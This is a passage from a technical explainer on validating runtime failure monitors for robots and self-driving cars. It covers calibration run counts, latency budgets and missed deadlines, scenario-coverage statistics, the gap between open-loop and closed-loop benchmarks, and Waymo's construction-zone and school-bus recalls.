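A sound approach is to take one number from each run. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the highest score in each successful run, so its 5% false-alarm rate applies to whole runs. If the runs are exchangeable, dependence within a run does not invalidate the rate. The team needs many runs, however, because the rank formula requires at least 9 for a 10% false-alarm rate, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. Jadhav and colleagues had five calibration runs in their tests on real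 robots, too few for a 10% threshold. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) had a few tens of runs and advises readers to treat its stated rate as indicative.

### What recalibration can repair

Resetting thresholds using live data can correct for a constant difference between simulation and reality. If the real robot's joints are consistently slightly noisier than the simulated ones, a few minutes of normal operation are enough to measure how much noise to allow. *SAFECAST* (2026) used real runs to calibrate a failure detector trained in simulation. On real robot runs, the detector scored 0.523 on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A detector trained and calibrated only on real data scored 0.478. Neither score is good, but the comparison shows that simulated data can be useful for training a detector even if it is not useful for setting the thresholds.

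Somebody has to check that the robot is working properly during recalibration, because a threshold set with a worn gripper would classify the wear as normal.

Recalibration moves a monitor's threshold but doesn't change how the monitor ranks runs, so it cannot help once failing runs no longer score higher than successful ones. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms through their monitor, with unannounced changes of task or control software. Before a change, a fixed monitor gave the failing run the higher score in 62% of pairs of one failing and one successful run. After a change, it did so in 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers also retrained the monitor's last layer after every run, using only whether the run had succeeded, the figure was 66%.

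The controller's own perception may need repair too. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites experiments in which recalibration made an object detector's confidence more accurate in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. After recalibration, the taxi's confidence would reflect its poor detection in fog, which might be enough to make it slow down.

A repair to a monitor is easier to confirm for false alarms than for missed failures, because normal operation gives thousands of chances to count false alarms, while missed failures can be counted only when something fails. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 10% of failures, a team must observe 29 independent failures, and the monitor must catch them all. At Waymo's recorded rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, recording 29 such crashes would take about 43 million miles of driving.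 A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about two years to cover that distance, and conditions would probably have changed again by then.

A monitor that can switch to a backup controller makes false alarms even harder to count. If the taxi brakes after an alarm and nothing happens, nobody knows whether the alarm prevented a crash or was false. In a simulator, engineers can run the same case with and without braking. *Dual Stress* (2026) did this for 85 simulated collisions, and braking at the alarm prevented 82 of them. It had not yet tested whether braking at other moments would have worked as well.

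Engineers can stage failures on a physical system, as Munn and colleagues did. Their 89% detection rate was measured on the mix of pushes, loads and faults they chose, and a robot in service may meet a different mix.

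## Can the analysis keep up with the sensors?

A monitor that detects every staged fault can still fail in service if its alarms come too late. Suppose a taxi is driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and its software takes 200 milliseconds to work out from a camera image that a pedestrian is 17 metres ahead. That distance was correct when the image was taken, but the taxi has since travelled 3 metres. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 14.1 metres to stop and has only 14.

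Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, write the stopping distance as

$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}+vL,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $a$ the braking rate and $L$ the latency. If the latency varies, the safety margin has to cover its largest value.

The model car that Ivanov and colleagues analysed has even less room. If it is pointing straight at a wall, as it nearly is when it enters the turn, one missed 100-millisecond cycle could use up 0.24 metres of the 0.3-metre margin in the proofs, and a second could use up the rest. The proofs cover neither case, because they assume a new scan and command arrive every cycle.

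### From the camera to the motors

In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026) timed each step between a camera image and the motors of a miniature car. The neural network that drives the car runs on a nearby desktop computer, so images and commands travel by Wi-Fi. The table shows the times in milliseconds for 528 images.

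| Step | Median | 95th percentile | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image travels from camera to computer | 27.4 | 30.6 | 44.1 |
| Computer decodes the image | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Image waits for the network to start | 13.0 | 26.3 | 74.8 |
| Network computes a command | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Command travels back to the car | 3.4 | 65.6 | 234.6 |
| Car's controller adjusts the motor signal | 7.4 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
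| Whole path | 59.5 | 118.7 | 308.1 |

The rows do not add up to the last one because each is a separate statistic. Timing only the network would give 2.5 milliseconds, about 4% of the typical total. A monitor that analysed each command before it reached the motors would add another row, but the car has none.

Even this budget omits some delay at both ends. The first timestamp excludes part of the time the camera needs to expose and read out an image. When Couto and colleagues filmed a millisecond clock on a screen, they measured 65 milliseconds from screen to computer instead of 27, although the screen caused some of the difference. The last timestamp marks a change in the motor signal, before the car physically responds. A full-size vehicle can respond slowly. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) estimates that a remotely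 driven vehicle took about 270 milliseconds to carry out a steering command, out of a total delay of about 500.

Full-size driving software has longer delays of its own. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured delays in a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The software took an average of 522 milliseconds to get from sensor data to a driving decision, during which a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 7.8 metres. One decision in a hundred took longer than 1,037 milliseconds (15.6 metres of travel), and the slowest took 1,418 milliseconds (21.3 metres). These figures exclude sensor capture and the response of the brakes.

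The programs spent 369 of the 522 milliseconds passing data to one another. He and Shi wrote a faster method for sharing data. They installed it in only one part of the vehicle's software, but estimate that using it throughout would reduce the average delay to 290 milliseconds. At 15 metres per second, the vehicle would then travel about 3.5 metres less during the delay, without any change to the neural networks.

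Timing the network in a laboratory can therefore show that a model is too slow, but not that it is fast enough. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) illustrates this with six driving models, which had to deliver each plan within 1.2 seconds on a real vehicle. One, ReCogDrive, missed the deadline by 4 milliseconds once the measurement included the whole path from camera exposure to finished plan. Another, DriveVA, missed it with every plan and typically took 1.5 seconds.

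### Why delays rarely show up in simulation

Many driving simulators have a synchronous mode, in which simulated time stops until the controller responds. In this mode, a network drives equally well whether it takes a millisecond or a second to process each image. A real car keeps moving while the network computes. In *DrivingBench* (2026), a test in which general-purpose AI models drove a Toyota Corolla, the car typically travelled about 4 metres between the last image that OpenAI's Astra received and the moment its command took effect.

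Engineers can add the delay back into a simulation. Weng and Yun did this in the CARLA simulator with a camera-based network, using four configurations with twelve runs each. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, at least eleven of the twelve runs reached the end of the route. At 200 milliseconds, at most one did, and nearly all had collisions. Performance dropped abruptly at around 150 milliseconds, so a team that tested only at 50 and 100 would have had little warning.

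The delay may not be the only cause. For delays of 100 milliseconds or more, Weng and Yun also made the network issue commands less often, so at the 200-millisecond setting the car was acting on images between 200 and 400 milliseconds old. *Beyond Planning* (2026) kept the latency at 100 milliseconds and reduced only how often a simulated car processed new images. At five images a second, driving deteriorated sharply if the car held each command until the next image. It remained good when a routine that takes less than half a millisecond kept adjusting the command between images.

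A delay that is tolerable at one speed may be dangerous at another. Couto and colleagues delayed a simulated copy of their miniature car by up to 300 milliseconds, and it never left its route, but at 0.15 metres per second it moves less than 5 centimetres in that time. They also point out that they simulated a constant delay in the camera images, whereas the real delays come in bursts and the longest ones affect the commands.

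Simulated parts also usually share one clock, whereas real sensors and computers each have their own, and these drift apart. Couto and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the clocks repeatedly, but an uncertainty of up to 1.9 milliseconds remained. Timestamps can also leave out part of the delay. On the Autoware vehicle, the sensor software stamps each reading when passing it on, after capture and transfer. According to *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026), those earlier steps take 50 to 100 milliseconds for an ordinary USB camera. With that delay, a monitor that treated this timestamp as the capture time would place a taxi travelling at 15 metres per second 0.75 to 1.5 metres behind its true position.

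### Scoring an answer when it is ready

Researchers usually score an object detector by comparing its answer with the image it was given, however long the answer took. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, compared it with the world at the moment of use instead. Their test plays a street video at 30 images a second. At each new image, it takes the detector's most recent finished answer and compares it with where the objects are now. If $y_i$ is the true scene at time $t_i$ and $\hat y_{\varphi(t_i)}$ is the last answer finished before then, the score is

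$$L_{\text{streaming}}=L\big(\{(y_i,\hat y_{\varphi(t_i)})\}_{i=1}^{T}\big),$$

where $L$ is any ordinary measure of accuracy.

When processing delay was counted, object detection accuracy fell from 38.0 to 6.2 on a standard scale from 0 to 100. A detector that takes 200 milliseconds per image is six images behind when it finishes, and by then a passing car may have moved completely out of the box drawn around it. Li and colleagues raised the score to 17.8, mainly by tracking objects and predicting where they would be when the answer was ready. Unlimited parallel processors raised it only to 20.3, because each image still takes as long to process.

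They also found that a detector sometimes does better by waiting for the next image. Suppose it is ready when the latest image is 30 milliseconds old and the next is due in 3. If it waits, its output arrives 3 milliseconds later but is based on an image 33 milliseconds newer.

Later work concentrated on detectors that finish each image before the next arrives. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) and its follow-up *StreamYOLO* (2022) explain that a slower detector skips images, so the test may compare its answer for the first image with the third image. If the detector is fast enough, the test always compares its answer with the next image, so the network has to predict only one image ahead.

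The same kind of scoring can show whether a safety verdict comes in time. *LAVQA* (2025) estimates collision risk for a vehicle that shares decisions with a human. In a right-turn scenario, a latency of 100 milliseconds delayed the high-risk warning by 0.29 seconds, and 200 milliseconds delayed it by 0.75 seconds. At 300 milliseconds or more, the risk estimate began to rise but did not reach the danger threshold before the collision. An ordinary accuracy score ignores delay, so it would not have shown this.

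### Slow cases and missed deadlines

A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take to run on a given computer, whatever the input and whatever else the computer is doing. Engineers of safety-critical software traditionally calculate an upper limit for this time and check that it is shorter than the deadline.

This is hard for neural networks on shared processors. Modern processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If another program has just filled the cache, the network has to fetch its data from much slower memory. Several networks may also compete for the same graphics processor, whose designers aimed for good average speed. Most runs are therefore quick, but a few take far longer. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that it is difficult to calculate a tight limit on such a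 program's running time, and that a cautious limit describes a case that almost never happens.

Measurement can't settle the question either, because the slowest case so far need not be the slowest possible. Couto and colleagues' slowest image took 308 milliseconds. If their 528 images were independent, the formula for paired tests would give 95% confidence that no more than 0.57% of further images will be slower, which still allows one every 18 seconds at ten images a second. The images were not really independent, since Wi-Fi conditions change. In three sessions only minutes apart, the 95th percentile was near 80 milliseconds instead of 119.

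Xu and colleagues accept that a controller will miss some deadlines and calculate how many the vehicle can tolerate. The engineer first states a rule, such as "at least two of any three deadlines in a row" or "never more than one miss in a row". The engineer also decides what the vehicle does after a miss. It can repeat its last command or send a zero, and it can abandon the late calculation or let it finish and skip the next one. The analysis then looks for the largest deviation from the path the vehicle would have followed without any misses:

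$$\text{Dev}=\max_{w}\ \max_{t}\ \lVert x_w(t)-x_{\text{ideal}}(t)\rVert,$$

where $w$ ranges over every sequence of hits and misses that the rule allows. A hundred cycles have more than $10^{30}$ possible sequences. One of their algorithms therefore tries every permitted sequence for a short stretch, such as 16 cycles, encloses all the resulting states in a slightly larger set and continues from there.

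The example is a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers every 20 milliseconds and sends a zero after each miss. The permitted deviation is 0.01 in the units of the model. With no more than one miss in a row, the deviation stays below 0.0070, so the car is safe. If two misses in a row are allowed, the calculated limit rises to 0.0169. The car may still be safe in that case, because the method overestimates the deviation. The car is stable in both cases, meaning that it always returns to its path eventually, so the usual test in control theory would not have shown the difference. The example uses a simple formula as the controller and a model that holds only for nearly straight driving, so applying the method to a neural network steering through a corner would take more work.

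An average miss rate is not enough to apply such a rule. Musau and colleagues' check missed its deadline in fewer than 0.1% of cycles, which at 20 cycles a second averages less than one miss every 50 seconds. But two misses in a row could occur if whatever slowed the first cycle lasted into the next.

### Keeping the monitor away from the neural network

If a monitor shares a processor with the network, the network can slow the monitor down just when both are busiest. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, separate the two on a single chip with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides the chip into two virtual computers, each with its own processor cores and memory. The hypervisor also reserves part of the cache and memory bandwidth for each side, so that neither can take the other's share.

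One side of the system runs the neural network under Linux. The other runs the monitor and the backup controller, and only that side can drive the motors. The monitor checks the state of the machine and whether a fresh command has arrived from the network. The backup takes over if the command is late, just as it does if the command is dangerous.

The researchers first tried this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting its balance. The controller acts every 4 milliseconds. Sending the pendulum's state to the network, computing a command and returning it took between 0.289 and 3.976 milliseconds over 10,000 measurements. All met the deadline, but the slowest by only 24 microseconds. The 10,000 cycles also cover only 40 seconds of operation, so the data can't rule out a missed deadline every 13 seconds or so. In this design, the backup controller would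 take over after a missed deadline, so the pendulum wouldn't necessarily fall.

The second machine was a rover that drives down a corridor using lidar. Sending a message to the network's side and back took 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of trials, and the full cycle met its 100-millisecond deadline in all 3,000 measurements. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar cycle.

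These are good results for small networks, which ran on ordinary processor cores. The researchers leave larger networks on accelerators to future work, and those are the most likely to cause conflicts over shared hardware. Several of the researchers are also affiliated with Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor. Isolation also doesn't prevent delays that arise earlier, so if the lidar delivers a scan late, the monitor receives it late.

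### What a fast check gives up

The proofs for the model car took over 40 hours of computing to cover seven seconds of driving, because there were at least 40 strips and each took more than an hour. The live checks are faster because their scope is narrower.

| Analysis | Computing time | What it establishes in the model | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof by Ivanov and colleagues | Over an hour per strip | The network keeps the car 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s | Live readings |
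| Live check by Musau and colleagues | 9–11 ms on average | The car hits nothing for 1 s if its steering stays fixed | The network's later commands |
| Stored set of Jäger and colleagues | 0.03 ms on average, after 100 minutes of preparation | The backup can recover from the predicted state | The network's later commands |
| Pendulum check by Nesti and colleagues | Under 0.0004 ms | The backup can recover from the present state | The effect of the next command |

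The pendulum check is so fast because the difficult work happens beforehand. The researchers calculate a matrix $P$ such that the backup can recover from any state $x$ with

$$x^{\mathsf T}Px<1.$$

The state consists of two angles and their rates of change, so the live check takes only about 20 multiplications. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee would require checking the next state as well, because one bad command could move the pendulum from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one. They left this out partly because timing was tight. They also argue that the region is smaller than the true recoverable set, and report that no such failure occurred in their experiments. That is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but for a vehicle with passengers, a team should calculate whether this margin is large enough.

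Perception software can save time by processing smaller images, but this makes it less accurate. In Weng and Yun's simulations, reducing the images to three quarters of their width and height had little effect on lane keeping but made the network miss more red lights. Switching to full-size images near traffic lights cut red-light violations to 15, from 42 with small images throughout, and all runs still finished without a collision. This method requires the locations of the lights, which a map could provide.

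### A timing test on the target computer

A timing validation has to use the computer that the vehicle will carry. Li and colleagues recommend hardware-in-the-loop testing because the same detector can score differently on different hardware. In this kind of test, a rig feeds the vehicle's computer recorded or simulated sensor data at the rate of the real sensors. The simulation must keep pace with real time, without pausing for the computer's output.

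The computer should also carry its full load, including every sensor stream, the monitor and the recording software. *ADPerf* (2025) found that obstacle detection in both Apollo and Autoware slows down as the number of detected objects rises, so an empty test track would give the best times, while a crowded junction, where a late answer is most dangerous, would give some of the worst. The test should last long enough for the computer to heat up. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System* reports that heat, queues and image decoding can raise a camera's delay from the usual 50–100 milliseconds to 150–200 milliseconds.

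Engineers should then add delays until something fails. The same study increased camera delay from 0 to 500 milliseconds in 33-millisecond steps, across 24 scenarios. Small steps help catch abrupt changes like the one Weng and Yun found. The most useful result is the delay at which the verdict changes from safe to unsafe, which engineers can compare with the delays they have measured. Some tests should use irregular delays copied from real recordings and apply them to commands as well as sensor data.

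Missing and out-of-order data need separate tests. In He and Shi's tests on a small onboard computer, one standard messaging system lost about 2% of camera messages. On Couto and colleagues' car, the longest gap between images was 1.04 seconds. A test can reproduce such gaps. It can also deliver an old image after a newer one to check that the software discards the old one. He and Shi's system numbers each message for this purpose.

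The test report should give the slowest times and the longest run of missed deadlines as well as the average. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists several tools that measure these delays in real driving software. One of them, TILDE, tracks how old each message is and detects missed deadlines during operation, so a team can keep measuring once the vehicle is in service. The team must also repeat its safety analysis with the measured delays included, because a "safe" result from a simulation that assumed no delay may not hold for the real vehicle.

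No test can reveal the slowest possible case, so the vehicle also needs a rule for when an answer never arrives. Couto and colleagues' car cuts its motors if it receives no new command for half a second, and it did so during the longest gap. The miniature car moves 7.5 centimetres in half a second, but a taxi at 15 metres per second would travel 7.5 metres. The taxi would need a much shorter limit and a data link reliable enough that ordinary gaps did not keep stopping it in traffic.

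## Do test scenarios represent operating conditions?

Timing tests, simulated runs and track tests cover only the situations that somebody has listed, such as a crowded junction. A taxi that passes every test can still be dangerous in service if the list omits a situation it handles badly, or if such situations are more common on the road than on the list.

### Where scenarios come from

"A pedestrian crosses in front of the taxi" is too vague for a simulator to run. An engineer first turns it into a scenario type by setting ranges, such as a taxi speed of 30 to 50 km/h and a walking speed of 3 to 7 km/h, and then picks exact values for each test.

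Many scenario types come from expert lists, which draw on standards, regulations and engineers' experience. The lists omit whatever the experts did not think of. Crash reports add situations that have hurt people, but they mostly record how human drivers fail. The lidar-guided model car drove into a wall because it was shiny, which human drivers rarely do.

Recorded drives show how often ordinary situations occur, but they contain few rare ones. If something happens once in a million miles on average, 100,000 miles of recordings have a 90% chance of missing it.

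An automated search can find combinations nobody imagined, but only among the settings engineers let it change. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) sorts these settings into five layers: the road, its signs and lights, temporary changes such as construction sites, the other road users, and the weather and light. Of the 32 testing methods it compares, most of them searches, at least 23 never varied the temporary changes, and at least 15 varied only the other road users.

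### The risk in service

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose measuring safety by the probability of failure per scenario, which is the chance that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from its actual service. Failure can mean a crash, a near miss or any other event the team cares about.

If type $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of service and the taxi fails in a fraction $\theta_i$ of such scenarios, the overall probability is

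$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\theta_i+w_0\theta_0 .$$

The sum covers the listed types, which Zhao and colleagues assume make up the whole operational design domain. The last term removes that assumption by including service outside the listed types, where $w_0$ is the share of such service and $\theta_0$ is the failure rate there.

Suppose the taxi passes every test of every listed type but actually fails in one in a million scenarios of those types. Unlisted conditions make up 0.1% of the scenarios it meets in service, and it fails in 1% of them. A fleet that meets a million scenarios a day will average about one failure a day in listed conditions and ten in unlisted ones. Making the taxi ten times safer in every listed type would prevent less than one of the eleven daily failures.

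Recordings of real service can reveal this problem, but more tests of the listed types can't. The team can draw recorded scenarios at random and check each one against its list. If 3,000 in a row are on the list, the team can be 95% confident that unlisted scenarios make up less than 0.1% of those in service. That would not rule out the example, and the team still wouldn't know how often the taxi fails in unlisted scenarios. If it cautiously assumes that the taxi always fails in them, it needs three million matching scenarios in a row to show, with the same confidence, that the unlisted term is below one in a million.

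In practice, the check will turn up new types, which the team adds to the list. The team can then estimate the chance that the next scenario will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of scenarios examined, a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 50 types appear only once among 50,000 recorded scenarios, about 0.1% of future scenarios will be of a type not yet seen. The method assumes that operating conditions stay the same, but Zhao and colleagues point out that new roads and roadworks keep changing them.

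### Correcting for a search that looks for danger

A search for failures concentrates on dangerous cases, so the share of its tests that fail says little about the failure rate in service. Importance sampling can correct for this by reweighting the failures, just as a team can reweight calibration photographs:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{x_j\text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)},$$

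where $p$ is a case's frequency in service and $q$ its frequency among the $N$ tests.

Suppose pedestrians stepping out at night in heavy rain make up 0.01% of the scenarios a taxi meets in service, and a team devotes 500 of its 1,000 simulated runs to them. The taxi fails in 100 of those runs and in none of the 500 ordinary ones, so the raw failure rate is 10%. To correct for the oversampling, the team weights each failure by the scenario's share of service divided by its share of the runs, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The corrected estimate is 0.002%, or one failure in 50,000 scenarios. Random sampling would need about five million runs to produce 100 such failures.

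The corrected figure is less certain than it looks. The 500 ordinary runs without a failure show only that the failure rate in ordinary conditions is below about 0.6%, which is 300 times the estimate. The team needs many more ordinary runs. It also needs accurate frequencies, because if night-time pedestrians in the rain are ten times as common as it thought, the failures are too. Weighting also can't correct for scenarios missing from the tests.

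Some searches choose each test based on earlier results, which makes the correction difficult because the exact probability of selecting a given case is unknown. The team then has to approximate $q$ or estimate the rate from a separate set of tests.

### When to stop, and which kind of testing to use

Teams often stop testing once they reach a coverage target, such as at least one test in every combination of speed and weather. Zhao and colleagues object that coverage does not measure the remaining risk and depends on how the team divides conditions into bands. A team with one test in each 10 km/h speed band has full coverage, but if it switches to 5 km/h bands, the same tests cover only half of them.

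Zhao and colleagues argue that the stopping rule should depend on how much remaining risk assessors will accept. For a limit of one failure in 100,000 scenarios, testing would require about 300,000 failure-free runs on scenarios drawn at random from those met in service, provided the simulator is accurate. After a failure and a repair, the team would strictly have to start counting again. Zhao and colleagues hope to reduce these numbers with Bayesian methods, which combine test results with prior evidence about the design, but they consider finding suitable prior evidence an open problem.

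Scenario testing seems the obvious way to find faults quickly, since waiting for rare events on the road takes so many miles. Zhao and colleagues show that it isn't always better. In their model, the vehicle has a single fault, and engineers repair it completely once a test triggers it. If the fault affects a share $q$ of service, the expected risk after $t$ random tests is $q(1-q)^t$. If the team instead runs $t_i$ tests of each type $i$, and each has a chance $d_i$ of triggering the fault, the expected risk is

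$$q\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-d_i)^{t_i}.$$

For example, if scenario testing divides 10,000 tests evenly among 100 scenario types, each type gets 100 tests. If a fault occurs in 1% of scenarios of one type, those tests have a 63% chance of finding it.

| Share of service taken up by the affected type | Risk before testing | Chance that random testing finds the fault | Chance that scenario testing finds it |
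|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 20% | 1 in 500 | Over 99.99% | 63% |

Under these assumptions, scenario testing does better when the affected type makes up less than 1% of service, because that type gets 1% of the tests. But the fault in the second row causes 2,000 times as many failures, so missing it is much worse. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. A search could find dozens of such faults, and fixing them all would barely reduce the risk.

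Instead of driving every mile, a team can draw scenarios at random from service recordings and rerun them in simulation. It then has to show that the simulated failure rate matches the real one. Zhao and colleagues illustrate a test for this with invented numbers, in which a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The test requires 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. An improved simulator with 58 near misses (2.9%) meets the requirement.

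They then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and get a rate between 2.7% and 3.0% for the simulator. Allowing the permitted two percentage points on either side, the real rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.0%. The 500 road scenarios had already narrowed it to between 1.8% and 5.0%, so the simulator runs did not narrow the estimate further. Engineers might still have learned from them where the near misses occur.

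### Scores that can reward leaving the road

Researchers often compare driving networks on open-loop benchmarks, which use recorded drives. A traditional score is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the network's planned path and the path the human driver took. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example where the human drove at 100 km/h. A plan to stay in the lane at 70 km/h has an error of 18.75 metres, because the car falls 8.3 metres further behind every second. A plan that keeps the speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, has an error of 0.90 metres, which makes it about twenty times better by this score.

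KE:SAI is a research group that helped create NAVSIM, a benchmark designed to correct this. NAVSIM simulates the planned path for four seconds and calculates

$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12},$$

where $NC$ stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $TTC$ for keeping enough time to a possible collision, $C$ for comfort and $EP$ for progress. Leaving the road makes the second factor zero, so the swerve scores nothing.

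NAVSIM can still reward risky driving. The network produces one plan and cannot revise it, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. The other cars also repeat their recorded movements, so a plan that cuts in sharply may look safe even though, on a real road, the driver behind might brake or swerve into someone else.

The 2026 AlpaSim challenge, which KE:SAI organised with NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab, runs closed-loop tests. It rebuilds recorded streets as three-dimensional scenes and renders new camera images as the car moves. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres or more from its route. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran six planners on 433 of these scenes and compared the results with NAVSIM scores.

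| Planner | Trained in AlpaSim | NAVSIM score (of 100) | AlpaSim score (of 1) | Scenes scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | No | 93.7 | 0.349 | 217 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 91.7 | 0.331 | 245 |
| AutoVLA | No | 89.5 | 0.185 | 299 |
| py123d_garage | Yes | 88.6 | 0.774 | 63 |
| Lao Siji | Yes | 88.5 | 0.907 | 35 |
| openpilot | No | 82.0 | 0.377 | 247 |

The planner with the best NAVSIM score failed half the scenes. In 142 of its 217 failures, it caused a collision or left the road. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to NAVSIM, because four planners had not been trained on AlpaSim's rendered images, which may have worsened their performance, and Gao and colleagues chose the final version of their own planner, Lao Siji, partly by its results on these scenes. The first three planners in the table rank in the same order on both benchmarks.

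AlpaSim also has limitations. On the track that Gao and colleagues used, scenes last only about 20 seconds, and the images are accurate only near the recorded route, according to *Argus* (2026). The other road users still replay the recording, so a car that stops correctly but sets off late can be hit from behind by a driver who would have waited in reality. *AETHER* (2026) found that replaying traffic this way systematically leads to planners being blamed for collisions they did not cause. Gao and colleagues also mention that the scoring ignores traffic lights, so running a red light is not penalized unless the car hits something.

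### Do the scores predict anything?

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planners tested both on recordings and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. Across seven planners, the rank correlation between displacement error and closed-loop score was −0.36. Rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the planners in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. A negative correlation is expected here, because a smaller error should go with a better closed-loop score, but one this weak could easily be due to chance.

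The NAVSIM score correlated strongly with closed-loop results, at 0.90 across eight planners, although with so few planners the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.5. Of its components, progress best predicted closed-loop results, at 0.83. Collision avoidance correlated at only 0.45, partly because all eight planners did well on it. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly. A planner's closed-loop score therefore depends heavily on how fast it drives, so a metric that predicts this score well does not necessarily predict safety.

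Open-loop scores may be more useful within one company. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as researchers enlarged one type of network. The pattern did not hold across different types of network.

There is less evidence from real roads. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from road tests of a driving network, replayed the first two seconds of each and simulated the next eight in closed loop. Simulated measures such as lane-centring error and the distance to the nearest road user correlated highly with those recorded on the road. This supports using short closed-loop simulations that start from real recordings. The study did not test open-loop scores, and simulations that agree with road tests on distances may not agree with them on rare collisions.

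### What practitioners trust simulation to test

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated vehicles at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees use simulation to run large numbers of scenarios and to test rare or hazardous ones, and they consider it good enough for some tests of planning and control. They trust it much less for perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor quirks are costly or difficult to reproduce. They test hardware faults and delays on the real computer or vehicle. One engineer added that compressing a network to fit the vehicle's computer can change how it behaves.

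None of the nine people reported an established way to decide when a set of scenarios is complete or realistic enough. They combine coverage figures, mileage targets and requirements with engineering judgement, and some admitted that time and budget also influence when they stop testing. One warned that computer-generated critical scenarios can be unlike anything on a real road. Such a small group cannot represent the industry, and seven of the nine were contacts of the researchers. However, the distinction they drew between planning and perception is consistent with the small-car experiments by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

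### Roadworks, school buses and floods

A test set can include a type of scenario but omit its dangerous variants. Waymo surely knew about roadworks before it took its driverless cars onto freeways. Yet in six events in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active roadworks.

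Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles over a problem in freeway construction zones. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the problem to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving priority to avoiding another freeway hazard, or both. The filing does not list the scenarios Waymo had tested, but the repair suggests gaps in them. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher among competing hazards, and slows the car when it detects a possible one. A test with cones and no other hazard could not have exposed the error in ranking.

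Any tests that Waymo's June software had passed did not represent the freeway closures its cars later encountered. The company returned to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, but nobody was hurt, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" despite corrective actions, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. By the end of the month, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

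A test scenario can also end too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then sometimes drove on while the lights were still flashing. These cars would have passed a test that ended once they stopped. Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle by November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA has counted happened after that. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair was adequate.

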